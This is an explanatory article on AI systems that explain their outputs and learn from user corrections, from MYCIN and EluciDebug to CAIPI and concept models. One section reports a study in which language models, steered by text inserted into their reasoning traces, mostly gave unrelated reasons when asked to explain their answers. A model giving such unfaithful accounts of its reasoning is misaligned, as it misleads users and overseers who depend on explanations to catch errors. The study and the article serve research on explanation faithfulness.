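# AI systems that explain their outputs and learn from user feedback: design, explanation quality and evaluation

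## What these systems are and how they work

Many AI systems can show a reason with an answer, such as the words that led a filter to mark a message as junk, the region of a scan behind a diagnosis, or a paragraph in plain English. Some also let the user respond to the reason. For example, if a mail program files a message under "sport" because of the sender's name, the user can move the message and also tell the program that the name was the wrong basis for that choice.

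These systems have five parts. The model turns an input into an output. The explainer produces the explanation, which is whatever the system shows as the reason for that output. The interface displays both. The feedback channel carries the user's response back to the system and limits what the user can express. An editable list of words, for example, lets the user express much more than a thumbs-down button does. The update step is meant to turn the response into a change somewhere in the system, but it can fail.

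*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) describes two ways to make a model's outputs explainable. Designers can choose a model simple enough to read directly, such as a weighted sum of a few familiar features, so that the model is its own explanation. Or they can keep a complex model and use a simpler one to explain it. The second approach works with whatever model performs best, but the simpler model differs from what the original computed and may leave out something important. All post-hoc explanations, which are produced after the output is fixed, risk seeming plausible to a reader without being faithful to the model.

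### One correction in EluciDebug

EluciDebug is a research prototype in which all five parts are simple enough to follow by hand. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, made it look like an email program with one folder per topic. Its model is a multinomial naive Bayes classifier, which sorts messages by counting words. For each folder c it multiplies the folder's share of the training messages by the probability of each word in the new message, and the folder with the largest product wins:

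score(c) = Pr(c) × Pr(word 1 | c) × Pr(word 2 | c) × …

Pr(word | c) = (p + F) / (sum of p + sum of F over all words)

Here F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages. The term p is a small number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1, which keeps an unseen word from making the whole product zero. EluciDebug also uses p to incorporate the user's corrections.

Take an invented case with two folders, five training messages in each, and a classifier that uses only three words.

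| Word | Count in hockey | Count in baseball | Probability in hockey | Probability in baseball | Probability in hockey after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ice | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| toronto | 1 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| season | 15 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

A new message about a hockey game contains "ice" and "toronto" once each. The folders are the same size, so only the words affect the scores. Hockey scores 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010 and baseball scores 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015. The program files the message under baseball with 60% confidence.

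EluciDebug explains this with a cloud of the words in the message. A word's colour shows which folder it is evidence for, and its size shows how strong that evidence is. "Toronto" appears large in baseball's colour because it is three times as probable in baseball messages as in hockey messages. "Ice" appears smaller in hockey's colour because it is twice as probable in hockey messages. The user can see that the classifier chose baseball because of "Toronto", a city with teams in both sports. She opens a bar chart of every word the classifier uses and drags the hockey bar for "ice" upwards. Suppose this raises p for that word from 1 to 6. Its probability in hockey becomes 7/25, or 0.28, so hockey scores 0.28 × 0.08 = 0.0224 against baseball's unchanged 0.015. The classifier moves the message to hockey, again with 60% confidence.

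Even in this small model, her correction also lowered the probabilities of the other two words in hockey, which she had not changed, because the probabilities within a folder must add up to one. "Season" used to be evidence for hockey and is now very slight evidence for baseball.

She could instead have labelled the message as hockey. In this example, that would also have raised the message's probability of hockey to 60%. But a label adds to the hockey count of every word in the message, including "toronto". For a later message whose only listed word is "toronto", the probability of hockey was 25% before any feedback. The label raises it to 35%, while the word correction lowers it to 21%.

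### What people did with it

Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes each to make a message classifier's predictions as accurate as possible. The messages came from two newsgroups, on hockey and baseball, which are hard to separate because they share vocabulary. The classifier started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty participants used the full version of EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word editing, and could teach the classifier only by labelling messages.

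People with the full version largely rewrote the word list. On average they added 34.5 words, adjusted 18.3 and removed 8.2, including most of the ten the classifier had started with. They labelled an average of 47 messages, compared with 182 in the control group, but their classifiers still performed better, with a mean F1 score of 0.85 against 0.77. F1 combines the share of messages placed in a folder that belong there and the share of messages belonging there that the classifier finds, and a perfect score is 1. Each action by a participant with the full version improved the classifier about twice as much as a control participant's did. Participants with the full version also rated it as more helpful and did not report a heavier workload.

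The advantage depended on the short word list, though. When the researchers re-analysed the labelled messages using every word in them, the control group's classifiers scored 0.94 and the other group's 0.87. Where labels are easy to get, many labels and a large vocabulary can beat careful correction of a small model. The control group never came out ahead at equal numbers of actions, so the study supports using explanations when labels or time are scarce. The editing tools may also have distracted people from labelling, since three participants who had the tools labelled no messages.

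Afterwards, all participants took a test of how well they understood the classifier, which asked them to predict the topic it would choose for each of twelve short messages and explain why. Participants who had used the full EluciDebug scored 15.8 out of 24 and the control group scored 10.4, which gives the paper's headline figure of 52% better understanding. Most of the gap came from words with no obvious link to a topic. The figure should be discounted somewhat because the EluciDebug group could see a word chart like EluciDebug's during the test and the control group could not. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of seeing explanations from the effect of being able to edit words, since the control version lacked both features.

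### Eight principles and where they conflict

The design is based on principles for exchanging explanations between a user and a model. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) list eight of these principles in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* and apply them to the whole field.

| Principle | What it means | In EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Be iterative | Let the user's understanding grow over many rounds | Each edit leads to new predictions and new explanations |
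| Be sound | Do not describe the model as simpler than it is | The display draws on the classifier's own terms: word probabilities and folder sizes |
| Be complete | Leave out nothing that plays an important part | The bar chart lists every word in use |
| Do not overwhelm | Keep the explanation readable | The classifier starts with ten words |
| Be actionable | Let the user act on the explanation itself | The user drags bars and adds or removes words |
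| Be reversible | Make harmful changes easy to undo | An undo button with no limit |
| Always honour feedback | Never appear to disregard a correction | Later labels do not dilute a word correction |
| Show incremental changes | Make small effects visible | Arrows mark numbers that rose or fell; a grey background marks messages that changed folder |

The clearest conflict is between readability and the goals of soundness and completeness. A designer can describe a neural network as if it were a decision tree, which is readable but unsound, or describe a model with 10,000 features by its top ten, which is readable but incomplete. Kulesza and colleagues avoided both problems by shrinking the model instead of the explanation. Their preliminary tests suggested that this would not reduce accuracy, since accuracy did not improve between ten words and fifty. But in the user study, the control group's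 labels yielded an F1 of 0.77 when the model used ten words and 0.94 when it used all of them.

Users may also not absorb everything a complete explanation shows. EluciDebug included folder sizes in every explanation because they are part of the calculation, but most participants in both groups failed every test question about folder size.

Following user feedback conflicts with accuracy whenever the user is wrong. EluciDebug rescales p as new labels arrive, so that a user's correction to a word keeps its weight relative to the evidence. A mistaken correction therefore also keeps its weight until the user notices and undoes it. Teso and colleagues concluded that no general method yet satisfied all eight principles.

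### What the feedback changes

In EluciDebug, dragging a bar changes both the current answer and how the program sorts later messages, because both depend on the same number. Many systems separate these two effects. When a user tells a chatbot that it misread a date, the chatbot may correct its answer while the underlying model stays the same. A rating can instead leave the current answer unchanged, while the developer adds the rating to the data for a future training run. Feedback may also change nothing, if the developer stores it but never uses it.

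Some of the methods that Teso and colleagues survey change how the system behaves without changing the trained model. They apply the user's edited rules to the model's outputs.

These differences matter to users giving feedback, who often cannot see them. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study of learning thermostats in which people stopped giving feedback when the device did not seem to respond to it. A user who expects a lasting correction but gets a single revised answer has a similar reason to give up.

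### Local explanations, global explanations and confounds

EluciDebug's word cloud is a local explanation, which concerns one output, while its bar chart is a global explanation, which summarises how the model behaves across inputs. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) makes the same distinction between explaining a single decision and explaining the logic of the whole model. The word cloud is also an attribution, an explanation that scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output.

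The scope of an explanation affects what a user can notice. She could see the shift in "season" described above by looking at the chart, but not from the explanation of a message that lacks the word. But an explanation of a single message gives her a concrete case to judge, while a chart of a model with thousands of features would be unreadable.

Both kinds of explanation can expose a confound, which is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. Weld and Bansal retell a case from Caruana and colleagues in which a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, probably because doctors treated their lung problems early and aggressively. The model was therefore highly accurate on its test set, where patients had received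 the same care, but it would have dangerously underestimated the risk for someone with asthma who had not yet been treated.

Physicians could spot the error because the model was a sum of separate curves, roughly one per feature, and the curve for asthma sloped the wrong way. Weld and Bansal suggest two repairs. An expert can set the asthma term to zero, so that asthma no longer lowers the predicted risk, but the model then fails to account for a real danger. Or the developers can add the missing feature, such as whether the patient had recently seen a lung specialist, and retrain the model. Asthma would then probably raise the predicted risk.

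Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, measured how much accuracy an image classifier loses when a confound stops predicting the answer. They trained the classifier on pictures of handwritten digits, each with a small added square whose appearance corresponded to the correct digit. The classifier scored 99.9% on its training data. On test pictures where the square no longer indicated the digit, it scored 78.9%, against 98.8% for a classifier trained without the squares. The drop was larger with pictures of clothing, from 99.5% to 58.3%.

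The researchers found the drop in the score only because they had prepared test pictures without the confounding squares. Developers usually test on a held-out part of the same collection, which here would also have contained the squares, so the score would presumably have stayed close to 99.9%. Someone must already suspect the squares to build a test set without them, and an explanation that highlights the corner of the picture can raise that suspicion.

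### From expert systems to chatbots

The idea of a program that people can both understand and correct is almost as old as AI. Schwalbe and Finzel trace it to a 1958 proposal by John McCarthy for programs that reason over statements in a formal language. The first well-documented working examples were the expert systems of the 1970s, which applied if-then rules collected from specialists.

MYCIN, developed at Stanford, advised physicians on bacterial infections and antibiotics. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule the program was working on, in the programming language LISP. His colleagues saw that the same rule in English would show a physician why the program was asking a question. A 1973 essay by Anthony Gorry, who had worked on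 a program for diagnosing kidney failure, provided a reason to develop the explanations further. Gorry argued that a program experts are to use and improve must lay out each step of its reasoning and the facts behind it, so that a physician who finds a mistake can correct it.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) includes a sample session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the user types WHY. The program prints the rule it is using, listing three facts already established about the organism and adding that if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strong evidence for a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again moves up the chain of reasoning to the purpose of identifying that family, and typing HOW moves down to the grounds for one of the established facts.

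TEIRESIAS, a companion program by Randall Davis, let experts correct MYCIN's rules. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) reproduces a whole session. MYCIN has named two likely organisms, and the expert objects that one is wrong and that two others are missing. TEIRESIAS displays the rule that produced the wrong one, which applies only when the organism's family is unknown. The expert replies that the rule is sound but that MYCIN should have been able to determine the family. TEIRESIAS then displays the rules that might have established it, with the clause at which each failed. The expert answers that those are correct too, so a rule must be missing. He types one in English and corrects the program's garbled translation. TEIRESIAS suggests adding a clause about where the organism entered the body, because similar rules usually have one, and he accepts. TEIRESIAS reruns the case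 with the new rule, and all three errors disappear.

This is a demonstration rather than a test, since Davis created the fault by deleting an existing rule and the program addresses the expert as "Dr. Davis". It still includes all five parts of the cycle, and it ends by rerunning the disputed case, a check that many later systems lack.

MYCIN's builders came to see that the program could print a rule but could not explain why it was true, because nobody had stored the underlying medical reasons. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, William Clancey's analysis of MYCIN, argues that making this knowledge explicit would make a system easier to understand and modify. Expert systems declined in the 1990s, largely because much of what specialists know is implicit and hard to write down as rules.

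When machine learning replaced written rules with examples, systems at first stopped explaining their outputs. Interactive machine learning in the early 2000s let people correct a classifier in quick rounds, for instance by marking regions of an image that it had misjudged, but showed them only its outputs. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) proposed restoring explanations to this process, and EluciDebug followed five years later.

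Explanatory interactive learning extended the idea to neural networks and other models that nobody can edit by hand. Friedrich and colleagues describe a four-step loop in which the system selects an example, shows its prediction with an explanation, obtains corrections to either or both, and revises the model. Correcting the explanation matters most when the model gets the right answer for the wrong reason, such as when it reads a digit correctly but the explanation highlights the square in the corner. The label is already right in such cases, so it can't be used to correct the model's reasoning. CAIPI, an early system of this type, turns corrections to explanations into additional training examples.

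Chatbots built on large language models changed both how systems explain their outputs and how users give feedback. A user can ask why the model gave an answer and receive a self-explanation, which is the model's own written account of its reasons. Many models also write a reasoning trace before the final answer. The user can object in ordinary language, without the rule editing that TEIRESIAS required. A chatbot can also readily supply the background that MYCIN lacked, including the textbook reasons why a rule holds. But the rules MYCIN printed were the ones it was applying, whereas a language model's self-explanation is more generated text, which may or may not match the computation that produced the answer.

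## Choosing the form of explanation and the corrections it allows

Users can correct only what an explanation shows them, so the form of explanation largely determines the feedback they can give. For example, they can strike out a word in a list of words or change a threshold in a rule. Teso and colleagues sort the explanations in interactive systems into attributions, influential training examples, rules and concepts. Written self-explanations from language models are a fifth form.

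An invented loan application shows how the five differ. A 26-year-old nurse who earns £38,000 through a staffing agency asks a bank for a loan. The bank's model gives her a score of 30%, and the bank refuses her because the score is below the 50% it requires. A loan officer who has to confirm the refusal wants to know the reason for it.

### Attributions

An attribution divides responsibility for the model's output among the entries on an applicant's form. LIME, a widely used method, does this without access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of the application, for example by changing only the salary and age to a typical customer's values. It then runs the model on each copy and fits a weighted sum to the scores, and the weights serve as the explanation.

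| Copy of the application | Model's score | Score from the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 30% | 25% |
| Typical salary | 55% | 60% |
| Typical age | 45% | 50% |
| Typical salary and age | 90% | 85% |

If all four copies count equally, the best-fitting sum attributes 35 points of her low score to her salary and 25 to her age. (LIME itself gives more weight to copies that resemble the original.) The sum is five points off in every row, because a typical salary helps more when the age is typical too and a sum can't represent that. The result also depends on which copies LIME draws. Without the last row, the weights would be 25 and 15. More copies make the weights steadier, but each one needs another run of the model. SHAP, another popular method, also relies on sampling and has the same drawback.

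Gradient methods use the model's internals to calculate how steeply the score rises or falls with a small change in each entry. This usually takes less computing than sampling, but it doesn't work for entries such as job title, which can't change by a small amount. It also fails if the model applies a cut-off at £40,000. A few pounds more or less make no difference to the score of someone earning £38,000, so the gradient for salary is zero even though salary may have decided the case. Teso and colleagues also note that some gradient methods give different attributions for two networks with identical outputs, and that others ignore a network's top layers.

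A stricter kind of attribution looks for the smallest set of entries on an application that guarantees a refusal, whatever the other entries are. If an applicant's salary and age form such a set, changing the other entries would not have prevented the refusal. These methods typically guarantee that the explanation is faithful to the model, but Teso and colleagues found in 2022 that no system built around user corrections had used them.

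The natural way to correct an attribution is to mark an entry as irrelevant. A loan officer, for example, can record in seconds that age should not count. But an attribution shows where the model found its evidence without showing what that evidence was. Teso and colleagues give the example of a picture in which the highlighting covers a red sports car. The prediction might depend on the presence of a car, on its being a sports car or on its being red. If only the colour is a confound, a user who marks the whole region as irrelevant also rules out the shape. A highlighted salary is ambiguous too, since it may be too low in itself or too low for the size of the loan.

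Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, tried two remedies with 24 people and an image model for identifying birds. In one version, hovering over a heatmap showed the name of the nearest part of the bird. Participants found it easier to connect pixels with meaning with these labels. In another version, they could edit the picture, for example by changing a red wing to blue, and see whether the prediction and the explanation changed. For the sports car, repainting it in the picture would directly test whether colour affected the prediction, which a label such as "door" would not show.

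Editing was harder, though. The six editable parts could be combined into 64 possible birds, and half the participants found this version overwhelming. In 61 of 72 trials, people changed one part at a time and restored it before trying the next, as in a controlled experiment. The researchers used mock-ups, so the study is evidence about how people read explanations, but not about whether real ones would have been accurate.

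### Influential training examples

The officer could instead see the past applications that did most to produce the refusal, perhaps three agency workers who defaulted. The direct way to find them is to remove one past application, retrain the model and check how the nurse's score changes. A bank with 100,000 past loans would have to retrain 100,000 times. Influence functions estimate the same effect without retraining:

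change in loss on x if z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here x is the nurse's application paired with the model's own answer, z is a past application, and n is the number of training examples. L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Each gradient ∇L lists how the loss on that application responds to a small change in each of the model's parameters. The Hessian H describes how the gradients change with the parameters, averaged over the training data. A large positive result means that z strongly supported the refusal.

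Inverting H takes the most computation, because H has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a million parameters, H would have a trillion entries, so practical versions use approximations. Teso and colleagues warn that the estimates are also sensitive to the model's complexity and to noise in the data. Some models avoid the calculation, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the answer from the most similar stored cases and can display those cases as the explanation.

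With this form, the officer can relabel an example if, say, one of the three "defaults" turns out to be a clerical error. CINCER, a system that Teso and colleagues describe, handles a harder case, in which either a new label or the old ones may be wrong. When a new label looks suspicious, CINCER asks the user to check it and shows the training examples that most support the suspicion. The user can relabel the new example, the old ones or both. HILDIF asks the user whether each example deserves its level of influence.

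Examples suit people who already reason from cases, as doctors do, but they don't show which similarity mattered. The nurse and the three defaulters may share a type of employer, an age group and a postcode, and the officer has to guess which of these mattered. A bank can show another customer's file to its own staff, but it can hardly show it to the applicant.

### Rules

A rule for the same refusal might be "refuse if salary is below £40,000 and age is below 30". When the model is a neural network, such rules come from a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, express the choice of surrogate as a trade-off:

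choose the rule set g that minimises: average disagreement between g and the model + λ × complexity of g

A larger λ gives shorter rules that match the classifier less closely. In the experiments, the surrogates usually had between 5 and 30 rules, and their F1 agreement with the classifier was usually above 80%. That is high enough to be useful, but some rules still misdescribed the classifier for some inputs. Covering the remaining cases takes more and narrower rules, and eventually the set becomes too long for anyone to read in full.

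A rule can also be local. LORE, one of the methods in Teso and colleagues' survey, generates artificial applications similar to the nurse's, has the model classify them and fits a small decision tree to the results. The explanation is the path through the tree that leads to her refusal. Neighbouring paths that end in approval show changes an applicant can act on, such as raising her salary above £40,000.

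The officer corrects a rule by editing its clauses. In one system that Teso and colleagues describe, a user can change an age in a rule from 26 to 30, delete a clause about gender or add a requirement that the applicant have a job. The effect of such an edit is easier to predict than the effect of changing a feature's weight. Each edit affects every applicant the rule applies to, so a mistake does more harm. Two officers may also make edits that contradict each other, so the bank needs a way to settle conflicts. Because the rule is part of the surrogate, deleting its gender clause doesn't change the original model unless a separate step updates that model too.

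### Concepts

A concept model computes its answer in two stages. The first, usually a neural network, turns the raw application into a few human-readable concepts. The second combines only those concepts, often as a weighted sum. Suppose the bank's model approves an application with a total of 2 or more:

total = 3 × (steady income) + 2 × (professional) − 2 × (heavy debts)

The model has classed the nurse's agency contract as unsteady income, and she is a professional with heavy debts, so her total is 0 + 2 − 2 = 0. The officer knows that the nurse has worked through the same agency for four years, so she changes "steady income" from 0 to 1. The total rises to 3, and the model approves the loan without being retrained.

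The explanation is largely faithful by design, because the second stage uses only the concepts. It also answers the sports car question if the designers included "red" and "sports car" as separate concepts. But the officer has to work out which stage is at fault. If the model misreads every agency contract, her correction fixes only one decision, and the model will misread the next agency worker's contract too. If the penalty for debt is too harsh, the concepts may all be right, and the weight on debt needs changing.

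Concept models take the most work to set up. An attribution method can be added to a finished model, but a concept model has to be built around a list of concepts, and past applications often have to be labelled for each one. The list may leave out something important, and a learned concept may not match its name. For example, a "steady income" score that partly reflected the applicant's age would still look sensible on the officer's screen. Teso and colleagues warn that such faults are hard to spot.

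Some systems let experts correct the concepts a model uses. In one method, experts answer questions such as whether taking lorazepam, a sedative, should count towards the concept "depression". In another, users see the part of an image that the model has learned to treat as a concept and accept or reject it with a single click.

### Self-explanations, reasoning traces and summaries

If the bank uses a language model, the officer can ask it why it refused. The model then generates an explanation from the application, its earlier answer and her question. This takes one extra response and needs no special method, but the explanation may not match the computation behind the refusal. The officer can correct the explanation by editing a sentence, for instance replacing "her work is temporary" with "she has worked through the same agency for four years". The edit can affect the decision only if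 the system feeds the new sentence back to the model and generates a new answer; otherwise it changes only the explanation.

An explanation written after the answer is different from a reasoning trace, which the model writes first and can read while answering. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, showed how much the two can differ. They gave three open models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each request, one item appeared more than 99% of the time, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. They then inserted a sentence at the start of the trace telling the model to leave that item out, with either an absurd reason (that the model hates humans) or a respectable one (that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name). Afterwards they asked why the item was missing.

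| Model | Item still listed, absurd reason | Item still listed, respectable reason | Inserted reason disclosed, absurd | Inserted reason disclosed, respectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 44% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 7% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 14% | 1% | 14% |

The inserted text clearly changed the answers, but the models mostly explained them with unrelated reasons, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. The disclosure rates may be somewhat low because they cover every trace with an inserted sentence, including those where the item stayed in the list and there was no omission to explain. An inserted sentence also differs from reasoning that a model writes unprompted. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that some traces take part in the model's computation, while others mainly rationalise the answer, even though they come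 before it.

Most users of commercial products don't see the raw trace, and in many cases they see no account of it either. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on recent models they have to request it. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* also describes showing users only a summary, for safety reasons. Google calls Gemini's summaries synthesised versions of the raw thoughts, and its *Gemini thinking* notes that a summary may be empty.

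When Google replaced Gemini's raw thoughts with summaries, developers protested, as VentureBeat reported in *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, replied that the change was "purely cosmetic" and that very few people read the thoughts in the consumer app. That may be true of casual users, but a developer trying to find the step where an answer went wrong needs the original text.

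A summary is also a poor place for corrections. Anthropic requires developers to send reasoning blocks back unmodified when they return a tool's results. The server reconstructs the full reasoning from an encrypted copy in each block, and it ignores any text a developer adds to a block that came back without a summary.

Asking the model to explain itself afterwards doesn't necessarily recover the trace either. OpenAI describes discarding the reasoning after each turn of a conversation, using its 2025 model o4-mini as the example. A model asked "why?" in the next turn would then have the application and the refusal, but not the reasoning that connected them.

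In the nurse's case, the trace might treat agency work as unemployment. The summary might mention only a review of her job and income, and the later explanation might give her salary as the reason. An officer who read only the later explanation would check the salary, find it correct and confirm the refusal. The officer would need the raw trace to see the actual error. To provide it, the bank would probably have to run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers one such model. Developers can read its raw trace, which OpenAI's hosted models do not offer.

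### When the model picks the cases for review

The officer's view of the model also depends on which applications she reviews. In explanatory interactive learning, the system usually chooses them by active learning, which selects the cases the model is least certain about. Labelling takes time, and the model tends to learn most from these cases. But this method can miss cases where the model is confident and wrong. Suppose the bank has lent to very few farmers, and the model wrongly refuses nearly all of them with high confidence. The officer will keep receiving borderline applications from agency workers instead. She sees the model improve on these applications and give sensible explanations, and concludes that it is ready for use without having reviewed the refused farmers.

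In *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) named this problem narrative bias. They illustrated it with 941 blue points and 100 red ones grouped in 25 small clusters on a grid. A classifier that had seen about ten examples recognised a few red clusters and confidently labelled the others blue. Active learning then kept choosing points around the clusters the classifier had already found. In the fuller paper, it was still doing this after 140 questions.

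That paper also gives a formula. If a user has reviewed T cases, then

narrative bias = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T) / T − R

where each L is the model's error on a reviewed case at the time of the review, and R is its expected error across all cases. If the model was wrong on 2 of the 20 applications the officer reviewed but is wrong on 25% of all applications, the bias is 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15. The review has made the model look 15 percentage points better than it is.

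However, the reviewed cases usually make the classifier look worse than it is, presumably because uncertain cases are hard ones. When the researchers tested two versions of active learning on 15 real data sets, this happened on 12 of the 15 with each version. They then planted confident mistakes by reversing the labels in 10 of 100 clusters and giving those examples 25 times the weight, and the reviewed cases made the classifier look better than it was on all 15. Narrative bias is therefore mainly a danger where confident mistakes are likely, which Popordanoska and colleagues say is the case when one class is rare or when the world has changed since the training data was collected.

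Their remedy, explanatory guided learning, lets the user pick the cases with the help of a global explanation:

1. The system trains the model and summarises it as a short set of rules.
2. It shows each rule with the cases that the rule covers.
3. The user looks for a mistake, either by scanning the cases or by finding a bad rule and supplying a counterexample.
4. The system adds the corrected example to the training data and starts again.

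The officer might never see a farmer among the cases the model selects, but she could notice a rule that refuses everyone with seasonal income. Showing her the rules while the model still selected the cases would not be enough, because those cases would still leave out the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

On the red and blue points, guided learning reached an average F1 of 0.70, against 0.55 for the better version of active learning. On lending data, guided learning scored slightly higher on the "credit" data set (0.64 against 0.61) but lower on a set of German loan records (0.53 against 0.59).

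In these experiments, a program simulated the user, and no people took part. The program usually chose the worst rule and then returned a real mistake that the rule covered. Nearly all the cases it reviewed were errors, so they were largely guaranteed not to make the model look better than it is. The researchers also simulated a less attentive user who found the worst rule only 50–80% of the time, and performance barely dropped. But even this user never judged a correct answer to be wrong, as a tired loan officer might. These results don't show whether real people can find confident errors by reading 30 rules.

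The rules also limit what even a perfect user could achieve. Popordanoska and colleagues show that if the rules and the model can disagree on up to a share ρ of cases, a user who removes every visible error may still leave the model wrong on up to 2ρ of cases. This limit adds two gaps of up to ρ each, one between the model and its rules and one between the correct answers and the best rules for them. With 5% disagreement, up to 10% of the answers could still be wrong.

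Reading a full set of rules also takes far more effort than checking one prediction. The researchers suggest a compromise in which the model normally picks the cases and the rules appear at intervals, on request, or when new labels stop making much difference. This seems a sensible default for a bank, because officers would read the rules only when checking single predictions no longer helped much.

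### Matching the explanation to the purpose

In *Human-XAI Interaction*, Chromik and Butz (2021) review 91 publications and recommend combining several kinds of explanation, starting with a brief one and adding detail on request. The officer might first see an attribution, then open the rule behind it, and then look at similar past loans if the rule seemed odd.

They also found that tools for adjusting a model differ by audience. Tools for AI experts mostly show numbers and charts, and the experts make their changes in their programming environment. Tools for novices give more explicit explanations and put the controls next to them. However, there is little evidence on which form suits which users. Of the 121 user studies that Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) examined in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, only 34 reported how much the participants knew about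 AI. For now, the best way to choose a form is to consider what each correction requires a person to judge.

| Purpose | Explanation | Correction | Expertise the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model from using an invalid feature | Attribution | Mark the feature as irrelevant | Knowledge of the subject, but not of AI |
| Clean up the training data | Influential training examples | Relabel an example | Ability to judge single cases and access to the records |
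| Change a policy | Rules | Edit, add or delete a clause | Authority over the policy and comfort with logical conditions |
| Fix a misread fact in one decision | Concepts | Change the concept's value | Knowledge of the case and of what the concept means |
| Change how much a fact counts in all decisions | Concepts | Change the concept's weight | Knowledge of the subject and some understanding of the model |
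| Find confident mistakes | Global rules shown with the cases they cover | Supply a counterexample | Long experience of the subject and time to search |
| Improve a written answer | Self-explanation | Edit a sentence | Ability to check the text against the facts |
| Find the step where a language model went wrong | Raw reasoning trace | Edit the step and generate the answer again | Technical skill and, usually, an open-weight model |

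## Turning corrections into changes in a trained classifier

In EluciDebug, users could change the model immediately by dragging a bar, because each word had its own probability. A neural network usually has no single number for "snow" that a user could lower. When a user marks the snow in a photo as irrelevant, the system has to turn that mark into new training data, a new training objective or a change outside the model.

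### Three cases for the reviewer

Suppose a classifier that tells wolves from huskies has learned to look for snow, because nearly all the wolves in its training photos stand on snow and nearly all the huskies on bare ground. A reviewer sees each prediction with an attribution that highlights part of the photo. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) describes three things that can happen.

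When the classifier is right for the right reasons, as when it recognises a wolf and the attribution highlights the face, the reviewer has nothing to correct. When it is wrong, as when it calls a husky on snow a wolf, the reviewer supplies the correct label. When it is right for the wrong reasons, as when it recognises a wolf but the attribution highlights the snow, the reviewer marks the snow as irrelevant.

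Teso and Kersting assume that a wrong prediction always comes with a wrong explanation, and they don't ask the reviewer to correct that explanation. The assumption is a simplification, since a classifier can base a wrong prediction on the right part of the photo, such as the animal's face. Skipping the correction also wastes information, because the reliance on snow is easiest to see in the misclassified photo of the husky. In their later survey, Teso and colleagues have the reviewer mark the snow in that photo as well.

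People care about wrong reasons behind right answers. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons by interacting*, showed 106 people a simulated classifier whose accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over 30 small images. All groups saw the same predictions, but those shown explanations that settled on a wrong rule still held this against the classifier, even once every prediction was correct.

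### CAIPI: correcting the model with altered copies

CAIPI, the method Teso and Kersting propose, handles a wolf on snow in six steps:

1. Query: the system picks an unlabelled photo, usually one the classifier is unsure about.
2. Predict: the classifier labels it "wolf".
3. Explain: LIME highlights the regions that contributed most, here the snow.
4. Correct: the reviewer confirms the label and marks the snow as irrelevant.
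5. Copy: the system makes several copies of the photo, changes the marked region in each and keeps the label "wolf".
6. Retrain: the system adds the photo and its copies to the training data, fits the classifier again and returns to step 1.

If the reviewer marks two regions and the system makes three copies for each, one correction yields six new photos. The system can fill a marked region with random values, another chosen value, or the same region from another photo of the same class. The last option would do little here, because most of the other wolves also stand on snow.

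A model with only two features shows why the copies help. Suppose "face" is +1 for a wolf's face and −1 for a husky's, and "snow" is +2 for snow and −2 for bare ground. Snow has the wider range because it fills more of the picture. The model computes

z = a × face + b × snow

probability of wolf = p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose every wolf in the training photos stands on snow and every husky stands on bare ground. Training with a mild penalty on large weights gives a = 0.60 for the animal and b = 1.20 for the background. The model classifies every training photo correctly with 95% confidence. But for a husky on snow, the animal contributes −0.60 to z and the snow contributes 2.40, so z = 1.80 and the model classifies the husky as a wolf with 86% confidence.

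Now the reviewer marks the background in every training photo, and the system adds one copy of each with a random background. If half the copies get the opposite background, retraining gives a = 1.68 and b = 0.28, and the probability that the husky on snow is a wolf falls to 25%. With three copies of each, b falls to 0.13 and the probability to 18%. The background keeps some weight because the training data still includes the original photos, in which wolves and snow are perfectly correlated.

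CAIPI needs only the classifier's predictions, so it works with any kind of model. However, it has to store the copies and retrain the model repeatedly. Explanations can also mislead the reviewer in early rounds, when a barely trained model may highlight almost anything. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018), an earlier version of the CAIPI paper, suggests showing explanations only after some initial rounds.

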